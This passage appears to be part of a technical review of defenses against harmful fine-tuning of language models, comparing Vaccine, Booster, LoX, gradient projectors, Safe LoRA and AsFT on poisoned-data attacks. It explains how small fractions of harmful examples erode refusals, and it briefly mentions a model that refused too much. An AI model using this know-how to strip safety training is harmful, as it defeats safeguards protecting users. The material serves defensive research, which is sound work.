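At each step, the method randomly selects eight layers, perturbs and trains only those, and freezes the rest. The chance of drawing a layer is proportional to its norm, so in a single draw between two layers with norms of 3 and 4, the probabilities would be 3/7 and 4/7. Frozen layers need less stored information, so memory use fell from 34.25 GB with Vaccine to 23.45 GB, low enough for a consumer graphics card.

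Liu and colleagues describe Vaccine's perturbation as uniform across layers, but its formula already makes the perturbation smaller in layers with smaller gradients. T-Vaccine uses gradients on harmful answers instead of safe ones, which requires a small harmful dataset, and trains only a few layers at a time. Either change could explain its improvement over Vaccine.

### Booster: making harmful examples less effective

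Booster acts on the weights. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, reason that fine-tuning breaks alignment because each step on a harmful example lowers the model's loss on harmful answers in general. They simulate one such step during safety training and penalize the drop it causes:

$$\min_w\; f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

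Here f is the loss on safe answers, h is the loss on harmful answers, α is the length of the simulated step and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, if the simulated step lowers h from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 5 × 0.6 = 3. If h falls only to 2.9, the penalty is 0.5.

For a small step, the drop is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster mainly flattens the harmful loss around the aligned weights without requiring that loss to be high. The hardened model started fine-tuning with a lower loss on harmful answers than the standard model, but its loss then fell more slowly and ended up higher.

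The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which take a lot of compute, so Booster drops them. Each training step then takes three passes: one on safe answers, one on harmful answers, and one on the same harmful answers after the simulated step. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used 8.5 GB more memory.

Both successor papers tested their methods on Llama 2 7B with 1,000 SST-2 examples and also reran Vaccine. Their safety data was better than in the original Vaccine tests, so the scores start much lower.

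| Poison ratio | T-Vaccine tests: standard | Vaccine | T-Vaccine | Booster tests: standard | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.20 | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

Averaged over all the poison ratios in each paper, T-Vaccine lowered the harmful score from Vaccine's 27.95% to 19.76%, and Booster lowered it from 28.20% to 10.94%. Average accuracy was 92.0% with T-Vaccine, compared with 94.4% for standard alignment. In the Booster paper, it was 93.0% with Booster and 90.4% with standard alignment. Standard alignment had lower accuracy in that paper mainly because of its results on clean data, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse too much.

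The gains varied by model and task. At a poison ratio of 0.10, Booster lowered the harmful score of Gemma 2 9B from 64.3% to 11.2%, but it lowered Llama 2's score only from 40.7% to 36.7% after training on AlpacaEval. Vaccine did worse than standard alignment on that task. T-Vaccine helped most on GSM8K, where its harmful score was 18.0%, compared with 34.3% for Vaccine and 69.7% for standard alignment.

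Larger datasets also weakened the protection. With the poison ratio still at 0.10, Booster's harmful score rose from 8.3% after 1,000 examples to 50.9% after 2,500. Vaccine's score after 2,500 examples was 73.8%, hardly better than the 75.3% for standard alignment.

Booster is sensitive to its settings, and bad ones made the model less safe than no defense at all:

| Setting | Harmful score with a workable value | Harmful score with a bad value |
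|---|---|---|
| Step length α | 8.3% (α = 0.1) | 72.4% (α = 0.5) |
| Penalty strength λ | 5.2% (λ = 20) | 77.2% (λ = 100) |
| Harmful examples available to the developer | 5.1% (50 examples) | 54.0% (20 examples) |

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise warns that Vaccine and Booster need careful tuning. A developer can choose their settings by simulating an attack, but can't be sure they will suit the data users bring.

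### LoX: extending the alignment direction

Vaccine and Booster require the developer to run safety training in a new way. LoX (low-rank extrapolation), which Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, introduced, instead edits a model that is already aligned. It finds the k strongest output directions U_k of the alignment direction V and moves the weights further along them:

$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{aligned}}+\alpha\,U_kU_k^\top V$$

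Suppose V = diag(3, 1), k = 1 and α = 1.25. LoX adds diag(3.75, 0), so the first entry of the total change from the base model grows from 3 to 6.75. If fine-tuning later subtracts 3 from that entry, 3.75 remains, whereas without LoX the entry would be 0.

To choose k, Perin and colleagues rebuild the model from the base weights plus only the strongest directions of V, and find the smallest number of directions that brings the attack success rate within one point of the aligned model's. Six directions per weight matrix were enough for a Llama 2 7B model they had aligned on 65,600 preference examples. They then fine-tuned the model with and without LoX and tested it on 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT as the judge. For comparison, they also mixed a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

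| Fine-tuning data | Attack success: no defense | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| "Absolutely obedient agent" examples | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

GSM8K accuracy fell only from 37.1% to 36.5%. Mixing in safety examples worked at least as well as LoX except on the purely harmful data, where three safety examples made little difference. LoX is therefore most useful when whoever fine-tunes the model won't add safety examples.

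LoX was less reliable on other models. With a Llama 2 model aligned on 22,500 examples, it lowered attack success after GSM8K training from 47% to 13%, but raised it from 69.3% to 81.3% after training on the obedient-agent examples. In two Mistral models, it lowered attack success after Alpaca training by only three points, to 77% and 66%. A higher learning rate on GSM8K also cancelled the benefit. If α is too large, the model produces nonsense, and for one of the Mistral models the largest usable value was 0.5.

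Perin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning erodes safety by counteracting the strongest alignment directions. They measure the share of the total weight change that lies along those directions, and find that it falls during fine-tuning and that models in which it falls more tend to lose more safety. But the share can fall without any loss along those directions. For example, if the total change goes from (3, 1) to (3, 4), the share along the first direction drops from 0.95 to 0.60, although the component along that direction is still 3. LoX raises the share by construction, so a higher share after LoX is not independent evidence that the share explains the added safety.

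A better argument for the strong directions is that extending only a few worked best. With six directions, attack success after Alpaca training was lowest at every α tested, and extending all of V made the model break down sooner. But Ponkshe and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that those directions carry only safety. Perin and colleagues also aligned their models themselves on a single preference dataset. In a commercial chat model, V reflects much more instruction training, and its strongest directions might have less to do with refusal.

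### Preparing once for unknown data

The developer hardens the model only once, whereas a penalty during fine-tuning adds computation to every job. The hardening also remains in the weights when they are released openly, although an attacker can keep training them.

Hardening can fall short because the developer doesn't know the users' data in advance. Vaccine prepares the model for disturbances up to a fixed size, which a long enough fine-tuning run can exceed. Booster simulates a single step on harmful data, but its standard test involves 2,000 real steps, and fine-tuning on 2,500 examples would take 5,000 steps. A constraint applied during fine-tuning can respond to the data as it arrives.

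The Booster tests include a comparison with Lisa, a method that alternates between the user's data and safety data during fine-tuning and limits how far the weights move in between. Averaged over four tasks, Booster had a harmful score of 14.6% and an accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 15.0% and 57.2% for Lisa. On one of the four, AlpacaEval, Lisa's harmful score was much lower, at 14.3% compared with 36.7% for Booster. Training on safety data during fine-tuning seems to help most when the task involves open-ended answers.

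The approaches can also work together, but their drawbacks accumulate. Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier training. On GSM8K, a strong penalty lowered the harmful score from 69.4% to 42.8%, about its level before fine-tuning, but accuracy fell from 20.2% to 6.2%.

Hardening during safety training is also difficult to add to an existing model. Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster were all tested on base models aligned by training them to imitate safe answers. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues left out because of the computation it requires. LoX can be applied after safety training, provided that the developer has the base weights.

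### How the early results have held up

Researchers still use these methods as standard baselines. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, compares against both Vaccine and Booster. However, the more recent tests are much less favorable to these methods than the original ones.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares Vaccine, Booster and a combination of the two. Before fine-tuning, all three models refused every harmful prompt. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the Vaccine model refused 30%, the Booster model 50% and the combined model 20%. Yet the combined model's answers had the lowest average score from OpenAI's moderation tool, at 0.315, compared with about 0.40 for the others. In the original Booster tests, combining the methods slightly lowered the average harmful score, from 45.1% to 41.2%. The combination therefore seems to help when measured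 by harmful content but not when measured by refusals.

In the Booster tests, the developer's harmful examples came from the same source as the users'. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) used different sources in *Jailbreak to Protect*. They fine-tuned hardened Llama 3 8B models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K. With Vaccine, the harmful score was 60.9% and accuracy was only 27.4%. With Booster, the harmful score was 58.1% and accuracy was only 40.0%. Meta's chat version of the model, fine-tuned with no defense, had a harmful score of 75.2% and an accuracy of 68.4%.

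Ham and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting to the developer's harmful data. That could explain Booster's result but not Vaccine's, because Vaccine never trains on harmful answers. Ham and colleagues don't report a run with matching sources, which would show how much the mismatch matters. Some of the accuracy gap may come from Meta's more extensive training rather than the hardening.

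In the broadest retest, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied seven defenses of this kind, including T-Vaccine and Booster, to Llama 3 8B, its chat version and Qwen3 8B. For each attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they comply.

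With the settings from the original papers, Booster left average harmfulness after malicious fine-tuning within 0.04 of the undefended score on the Llama chat model and Qwen3. T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from between 38% and 46% to below 10%, roughly the level of guessing, and their harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

These attacks were much stronger than the ones the defenses were designed for, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned Booster's settings against it. Harmfulness after the attack then fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the tuned models still scored at least 0.82. Booster can therefore protect some models against brief fine-tuning on lightly poisoned data, if the developer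 has tuned it for similar conditions.

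## Why an update that starts out harmless can still reach safety-critical weights

Fine-tuning on harmless data can seem to leave safety intact at first and then damage it. To explain this, Springer and colleagues propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safety depends on a few sharply curved directions in the weights, which the first updates for a new task barely touch. In their account, the task gradient changes as the weights move, which steers later updates toward those directions. They conclude that defenses that project updates away from sensitive directions, such as GuardSpace, protect a model only temporarily.

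Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning updates are not random, because the task determines their direction. If updates were random and safety depended on d directions in a model with n weights, only about d/n of an update's squared length would lie in those directions, which would suggest that fine-tuning is safe.

### The alignment instability condition

Let θ\* be the aligned weights, g the gradient of the task loss there, and F the Fisher matrix for safety. The d strongest directions of F form the sensitive subspace, and P projects onto it. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

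1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first task gradient lies almost outside the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the change in the gradient along the path points partly into the sensitive subspace, so ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ for some γ above zero.

Here ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, and ∇g g is the acceleration of the weights as training follows the gradient. The factor F^½ scales each movement by how much it affects safety.

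Suppose a model has an ordinary weight a and a safety-critical weight s, both starting at zero, and its task loss is −a − as. Gradient descent moves (a, s) in the direction (1 + s, a). This direction is (1, 0) at first, so the first update does not change s. Once a has grown to 0.1, the second component is 0.1, so training also increases s.

### From a bending path to the fourth power

Let t be training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For small steps, the weights move by

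$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g+O(t^3)$$

The first term is movement in a straight line, and the second condition keeps it almost entirely out of the sensitive subspace. The second term comes from the bend, and the third condition puts part of it inside. The movement m(t) into the sensitive subspace, weighted by F^½, is therefore at least

$$m(t)\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-c\,\varepsilon t-O(t^3)$$

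where c depends on the largest eigenvalue of F. The loss of safety is about half the square of this movement. When the t² term dominates, that gives

$$\tfrac12 m(t)^2\;\gtrsim\;\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

In the two-weight example, a grows like t and s grows like t²/2. If the sensitivity of s is 8, the safety loss is ½ × 8 × s², which works out to t⁴. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 moves s from 0.005 to 0.02 and multiplies the safety loss by 16, from 0.0001 to 0.0016.

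The factor of 16 applies to a lower bound, and only early in training. At the very start, the εt term outweighs the t² term and the bound is uninformative. Later, the terms the expansion omits become important. Growth over whole training runs looks quite different. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on medical, legal and coding data in turn. Without a defense, its safety score had fallen by 13.1 points after the first domain and by 29.9 after the second, a little more than double.

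The loss also grows slowly at first because it scales as t⁴, so an initial gradient orthogonal to the sensitive subspace delays the damage. If the first gradient already overlapped with that subspace, the loss would grow as t² and appear sooner.

The derivation assumes a smooth task loss and training that follows the gradient in tiny steps, but most fine-tuning uses AdamW, which rescales the gradient. It also assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers on the safety data, though an appendix relaxes this assumption.

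The proof also has a gap. The Fisher approximation leaves an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (0.001 compared with 0.0001 at t = 0.1). Springer and colleagues carry this error to the last line and then drop it. The gap can probably be closed if the first gradient lies along perfectly flat directions. A t³ term there would make the safety loss negative on one side of t = 0, and the KL divergence they use to measure it can't be negative. But other terms of order t⁴ would remain and could cancel part of the result.

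### What the experiments support

Springer and colleagues checked the first condition by computing the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, and found that its eigenvalues fell steeply. A hundred examples can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was inevitable. Two other studies offer better evidence because they include controls. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. In SafeAnchor, about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the total on safety data, while random training examples gave a nearly flat spectrum.

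Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table shows the averages.

| Training data | LoRA: Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Full fine-tuning: Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
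| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.63 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.15 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama LoRA runs ended with a harmfulness score of 1.10, no worse than before. In Qwen3 with LoRA, fine-tuning on ordinary math problems weakened safety more than fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples chosen to weaken it.

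An overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, was also computed for each run, with the weight change treated as one long vector and randomly compressed to save computation. After full fine-tuning, the score was higher for the harmful and bad-advice datasets than for the benign ones, but it did not clearly distinguish the chosen Alpaca examples. With LoRA, which most of the defenses use, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. The score also quadruples when an update doubles in length, so it depends on the update's size as well as its direction.

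The overlap score measures where an update ended, so it can't show that the path started outside the sensitive subspace and curved into it. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature coupling, which they say would take too much computation. They also did not track safety loss over time to test the fourth-power relationship, or train a model with a null-space defense.

A simpler explanation may be enough for some of these results. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on the side effects of fine-tuning under a least-squares loss. The bound depends on tangent-space overlap, which is roughly how much the new examples and the model's other behavior depend on the same weight directions. If this overlap exists from the start, fine-tuning can cause side effects without its path curving. *RefusalGuard* reports this kind of immediate interference during training on ten harmful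 examples, where the gradient updates were not orthogonal to the refusal directions.

### What an exact projector prevents

The fourth-power result describes training without a defense. A projector applied at every step replaces the gradient g with (I − P)g. Because P(I − P) = 0, the total movement into the subspace is

$$P\big(\theta(t)-\theta^*\big)=-\int_0^t P(I-P)\,g(\theta(u))\,du=0$$

This holds regardless of how strongly the task loss is curved. In the two-weight example, the projector removes the push on s at every step, so s stays at zero while a keeps growing. Springer and colleagues' criticism applies to a defense that only checks whether the first gradient is harmless, not to an exact projector that acts throughout training, provided the subspace is correct and stays correct.

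*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that computes a projector once on the aligned model and applies it to every weight update, much as Zhang and colleagues do in GuardSpace.

A projector may fail because it protects the wrong subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues found no linear subspace that captures safety alone, so any estimate of a safety subspace is likely to leave something out. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues enlarged the protected subspace from 80% to 95% of the Fisher total, the safety score rose from 82.8 to 85.9, and the task score fell from 62.0 to 59.8.

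The constraint may also be a soft penalty, such as ProCon's, which allows some movement whenever that reduces the task loss enough. Even a strict projection can let some movement through if the optimizer changes the step afterward. Suppose the sensitive direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. If AdamW halves the first entry, the step becomes (0.5, −1) and is no longer perpendicular. SafeAnchor projects gradients and then trains with AdamW, so its projection isn't exact. Projecting the weight update after the optimizer computes it avoids this problem.

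The remaining possibility is that the sensitive subspace itself moves. Suppose safety depends on s + a²/2 instead of s alone. At the start, where a = 0, only small changes in s affect safety to first order. By the time a reaches 0.2, the sensitive direction in (a, s) coordinates has turned from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1).

| Training until a = 0.2 | s | s + a²/2 | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projector | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0064 |
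| Projector fixed at the start | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Projector recomputed at every step | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed projector works exactly as designed but still loses some safety. With the recomputed projector, s can fall to offset the growth in a.

### How far the sensitive directions turn

Springer and colleagues say that projections must follow the subspace as it changes, but their main theorem uses the subspace at the starting point. An appendix allows the subspace to rotate, but this weakens the lower bound. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether rotation defeats fixed projectors.

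SafeAnchor provides the most direct test. It computes a Fisher matrix for each layer's LoRA parameters from 500 safety examples and removes its strongest directions from the task gradient. After training on each domain, it measures the directions again and merges the new ones with the old. It also penalizes changes in the model's outputs on safety examples and briefly retrains the model if refusals drop too far. The safety score averages refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

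| Version | Safety score after three domains | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Full method with a fixed subspace | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Full method | 85.2 | 61.4 |

The original model's safety score was 91.4. The full method scored 41.6 points higher than LoRA. The version with a fixed subspace achieved 36.5 points of that gain, and updating the subspace added the other 5.1. Some of the fixed version's gain came from the output penalty and the retraining. The relaxed projection, which allows more movement inside the protected subspace, was safer than the strict one. This is hard to explain if the subspace contains what matters for safety and little else.

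Guo and colleagues also measured the rotation. The average cosine between the main directions was 0.87 to 0.91 from one domain to the next, and 0.82 from the original model to the final one. A direction with a cosine of 0.82 to the original has about a third of its squared length outside it. These figures may understate the rotation, because they appear to compare the merged subspaces, which retain old directions. Still, random subspaces would have a cosine of about 0.006, so the original directions remained a useful guide through three rounds of training.

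Harmful data may move the directions faster. *RefusalGuard* reports that the refusal cone drifted steadily from its original position during training on the ten harmful examples. This drift was measured in hidden states, so it doesn't show how far the sensitive weight directions turned.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) infers from losses before and after fine-tuning that the region responsible for safety is left largely undisturbed. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average loss on harmful content was 8.54 before fine-tuning and 8.09 after it, while the loss on benign content fell from about 1.9 to between 1.1 and 1.2. The losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning were also highly correlated. But these losses could stay similar even if the weight directions that control them had changed.

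Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, suggest another way to set the limit. In the usual approximation, ½ δᵀFδ, the safety loss depends only on the total weight change δ, not on the path taken. All changes with a loss below some budget form an ellipsoid, narrow in sensitive directions and long in the others. In the original two-weight example, a budget of 0.0016 allows s to move by up to 0.02 and puts no limit on a. A developer could check the total change against this region. But the region is calculated from F at the starting point, so it too becomes unreliable if the sensitive directions change.

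Recomputing the subspace more often is feasible. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does so every K steps for the reverse problem, protecting general abilities during safety training. Each refresh takes a few extra gradient computations on small batches. The same schedule could protect safety during task training, but the new measurements would come from a model that has already drifted. If the model has begun to comply with harmful requests, those measurements may no longer show what the original refusals depended on. SafeAnchor partly addresses this by merging old and new directions.

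### The link between recognizing harm and refusing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that alignment connects a model's existing representations of harmful content to refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this connection in the last layers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Alpaca and measured attack success on HEx-PHI. ASAM, one of the methods they compared, steers training toward regions where the loss is flat.

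| Training | Attack success: 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU accuracy: 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

Before training, attack success was 6.2% and MMLU accuracy was 68.6%. The paper stresses that safety collapses while other abilities decline only mildly. That is fair for Qwen2.5 7B after 100 examples, when its MMLU accuracy was down three to five points. But Llama lost almost 14 points, and after 5,000 examples its score was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

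The main evidence about location comes from Fisher matrices. In a Llama model with extra safety training, 100 Alpaca examples made the safety loss flatter in the middle layers but sharper at the end. In the last layer's final MLP matrix, the largest eigenvalue grew 11.2-fold. In a similar test with science questions, it grew only about 1.2-fold.

Part of this sharpening may result from the lost refusals. The researchers computed the gradients from fixed refusal answers, and these gradients grow as the model becomes less likely to give those answers. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the error on that token rises from 0.01 to 0.10, and its square, which enters the Fisher matrix, rises a hundredfold. This effect doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the change in the last layers may still be informative.

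Refusals are easy to restore, which supports the idea that the model still recognizes harm. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less. But this opening could also make a model refuse harmless requests, which the paper doesn't test. The classifiers Cao and colleagues trained are better evidence, because they distinguished harmful from harmless requests even in models that had stopped refusing.

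The guard classifier Granite Guardian doesn't fit this account. Hossain and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning destroyed its boundary between harmful and harmless inputs. Repairing the last layers would not help a model whose earlier layers no longer pass on that distinction.

### Where a constraint should act

Even if fine-tuning mainly breaks the last step before the answer, protecting the late layers may not preserve refusal, because the layer where refusal fails need not be the one whose weights caused the failure. Copying the aligned model's final hidden state into the fine-tuned model can't identify which weights are responsible, since that state depends on every earlier layer. A more informative test would copy only the aligned model's late-layer weights and keep the fine-tuned early layers. If refusals returned, freezing or projecting the late weights might be enough.

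Existing results suggest that constraining only some layers often wouldn't be enough. ProCon gave much weaker protection when it penalized only the last layer, and Chhabra and colleagues traced most of the loss of a refusal signal to earlier layers. But in Zhu and colleagues' 3B model, much of the drift arose in late layers that the first penalty didn't cover.

A more robust constraint applies to the model's outputs on harmful requests and can correct weights in any layer. Distillation on stored safety examples works this way. It doesn't require identifying the sensitive weight directions, and it still applies when those directions rotate. However, it can only correct changes that show up in the model's responses to the stored requests. A projector can complement it by limiting how far the weights move between corrections. In SafeAnchor, adding such an output penalty to the relaxed projection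 raised the safety score by another 1.3 points.

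## How much safety is kept and what it costs when methods are compared

Most results so far come from the people who designed the method being tested. A rerun by another team is a harder test, although that team usually has its own method to promote. Several teams have rerun Safe LoRA and AsFT. They mostly confirm that both methods reduce harmful answers, but they often find a larger drop in task performance than the original papers suggest.

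### Reruns of Safe LoRA and AsFT

Du and colleagues tested Safe LoRA against ProCon. Ham and colleagues tested both methods against their own defense, Buffer-and-Reinforce, and Zhang and colleagues list both in their GuardSpace comparisons. Each cell below gives the safety measure, then task accuracy. The ProCon tests measure attack success by matching phrases, while the other tests use the harmful score, judged by the moderation model Beaver-Dam-7B.

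| Tests | Model and task | Poison ratio | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCon | Llama 2 7B, reasoning and dialogue | 0 | 61.2%, 66.0% | 42.6%, 57.2% | – |
| ProCon | Llama 2 7B, reasoning and dialogue | 0.006 | 67.1%, 66.6% | 38.7%, 64.4% | – |
| ProCon | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 0 | 51.4%, 32.2% | 33.6%, 28.8% | – |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.10 | 75.2%, 69.0% | 26.6%, 73.3% | 26.7%, 68.4% |
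| Buffer-and-Reinforce | Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 0.10 | 79.4%, 95.8% | 22.2%, 86.8% | 56.4%, 94.7% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | Llama 3 8B, AG News | 0.10 | 78.2%, 87.8% | 31.8%, 79.8% | 24.0%, 81.0% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 0.10 | 59.1%, 80.0% | 7.8%, 78.8% | 5.5%, 77.4% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 0.10 | 72.2%, 79.6% | 14.2%, 56.8% | 23.5%, 58.0% |
| GuardSpace | Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 0.10 | 30.0%, 66.4% | 10.4%, 50.4% | 7.2%, 63.4% |
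| GuardSpace | Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 0.10 | 50.0%, 69.8% | 6.0%, 77.0% | 4.8%, 74.2% |

The table leaves out GuardSpace's Llama 2 scores for Safe LoRA and AsFT, which were almost certainly copied from Yang and colleagues. The Qwen2 and Gemma scores may also be copied, since Yang and colleagues mention GSM8K results for other models.

The closest match between an original result and a rerun is Llama 3 8B on AG News, with 1,000 examples and a poison ratio of 0.10 in both. In the AsFT paper, AsFT lowered the harmful score by 58 points and raised accuracy by 2 points compared with LoRA. In the rerun by Ham and colleagues, it lowered the harmful score by 54 points but reduced accuracy by almost 7. Safe LoRA's accuracy loss grew from 2.5 points to 8. The harmful examples came from different datasets, which can change the harmful score substantially. When the AsFT paper switched the harmful examples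 for Llama 2 to BeaverTails, the source used in the rerun, AsFT's harmful score rose from 4.0% to 14.4%.

Neither method is consistently safer than the other. One entry for Safe LoRA is doubtful because Ham and colleagues report an average harmful score of 20.7% and an average accuracy of 79.4% over the three models, but the individual scores average 16.0% and 69.5%.

Comparisons can also omit methods that perform badly. Zhang and colleagues tried SaLoRA, which keeps an adapter's effect orthogonal to the features behind a model's safe behavior, but left it out because it did worse than every other baseline. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a separate test in which, with 5% harmful data, SaLoRA reduced attack success from the 94% to 96% seen with LoRA to 84% on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model. With benign data there was little damage to prevent,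 since even ordinary LoRA raised the Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. SaLoRA raised it to 99%.

### Short labels, long answers and harder tests

Du and colleagues argue that defenses look good on classification data such as SST-2 and AG News but fail on reasoning and dialogue. Safe LoRA fits this pattern in the AsFT paper's Llama 2 tests, where its harmful score was 5.6% on AG News and 11.2% on SST-2 but 36.0% on GSM8K.

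A likely reason is the length of the target answers. A news label is only a word or two, so the model soon learns to predict it, and after that the loss changes the weights very little. A worked solution has many more tokens, and it also trains the model to start answering any request in full, which competes directly with refusing. No experiment here isolates this effect, though, and some results go against it. Safe LoRA scored 5.2% on AlpacaEval, whose instructions call for open-ended answers, and in the Llama 3 reruns it did slightly better on GSM8K than on AG News.

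The ProCon tests also involved far more training. The model trained on 16,659 examples for ten epochs, so it processed about 167,000 examples counting repeats, compared with 10,000 in the standard AsFT setup and 3,000 in the Llama 3 reruns. The learning rate was four times AsFT's and twenty times the rate used for GSM8K in the reruns.

The ProCon safety tests were also harder, because four of their six sets of requests are jailbreaks. After training on reasoning and dialogue, Safe LoRA's average harmfulness, rated by GPT-4o on a scale of 1 to 5, was 1.43 on the two sets of plain requests and 3.60 on the four sets of jailbreaks. Much of its apparent weakness on reasoning data therefore comes from attacks that the harmful scores in the AsFT tables don't cover.

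### Settings and who chose them

Ham and colleagues tuned each competing method on Llama 3 8B and GSM8K, choosing a penalty weight of 10 for AsFT and a similarity threshold of 0.6 for Safe LoRA.

| Method and setting | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AsFT, weight 1 | 38.0% | 63.5% |
| AsFT, weight 5 | 29.7% | 67.1% |
| AsFT, weight 10 | 26.0% | 68.3% |
| AsFT, weight 20 | 25.1% | 67.8% |
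| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.5 | 29.9% | 73.0% |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.6 | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.7 | 21.6% | 69.3% |

Safe LoRA shows the expected trade-off, since a higher threshold selects more updates for projection, which makes the model safer but less accurate. AsFT doesn't follow this pattern. Its accuracy fell from 68.4% without a penalty to 63.5% with a penalty weight of 1, then rose again with heavier penalties. A penalty that only restrains learning shouldn't have this effect, so the AsFT runs may differ from the LoRA run without a penalty in some other way.

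The search helped AsFT. Yang and colleagues use a weight of 1 and say that anything from 0.1 to 10 generally works, but in the rerun, a weight of 1 would have given a harmful score 12 points higher. The scores from the search also appear in the main tables, so Ham and colleagues seem to have chosen the settings using the test results, which would favor the rival methods if anything. They describe only this one search, and a threshold chosen for Llama 3 may be a poor choice for Qwen3, where Safe LoRA lost 23 points of accuracy.

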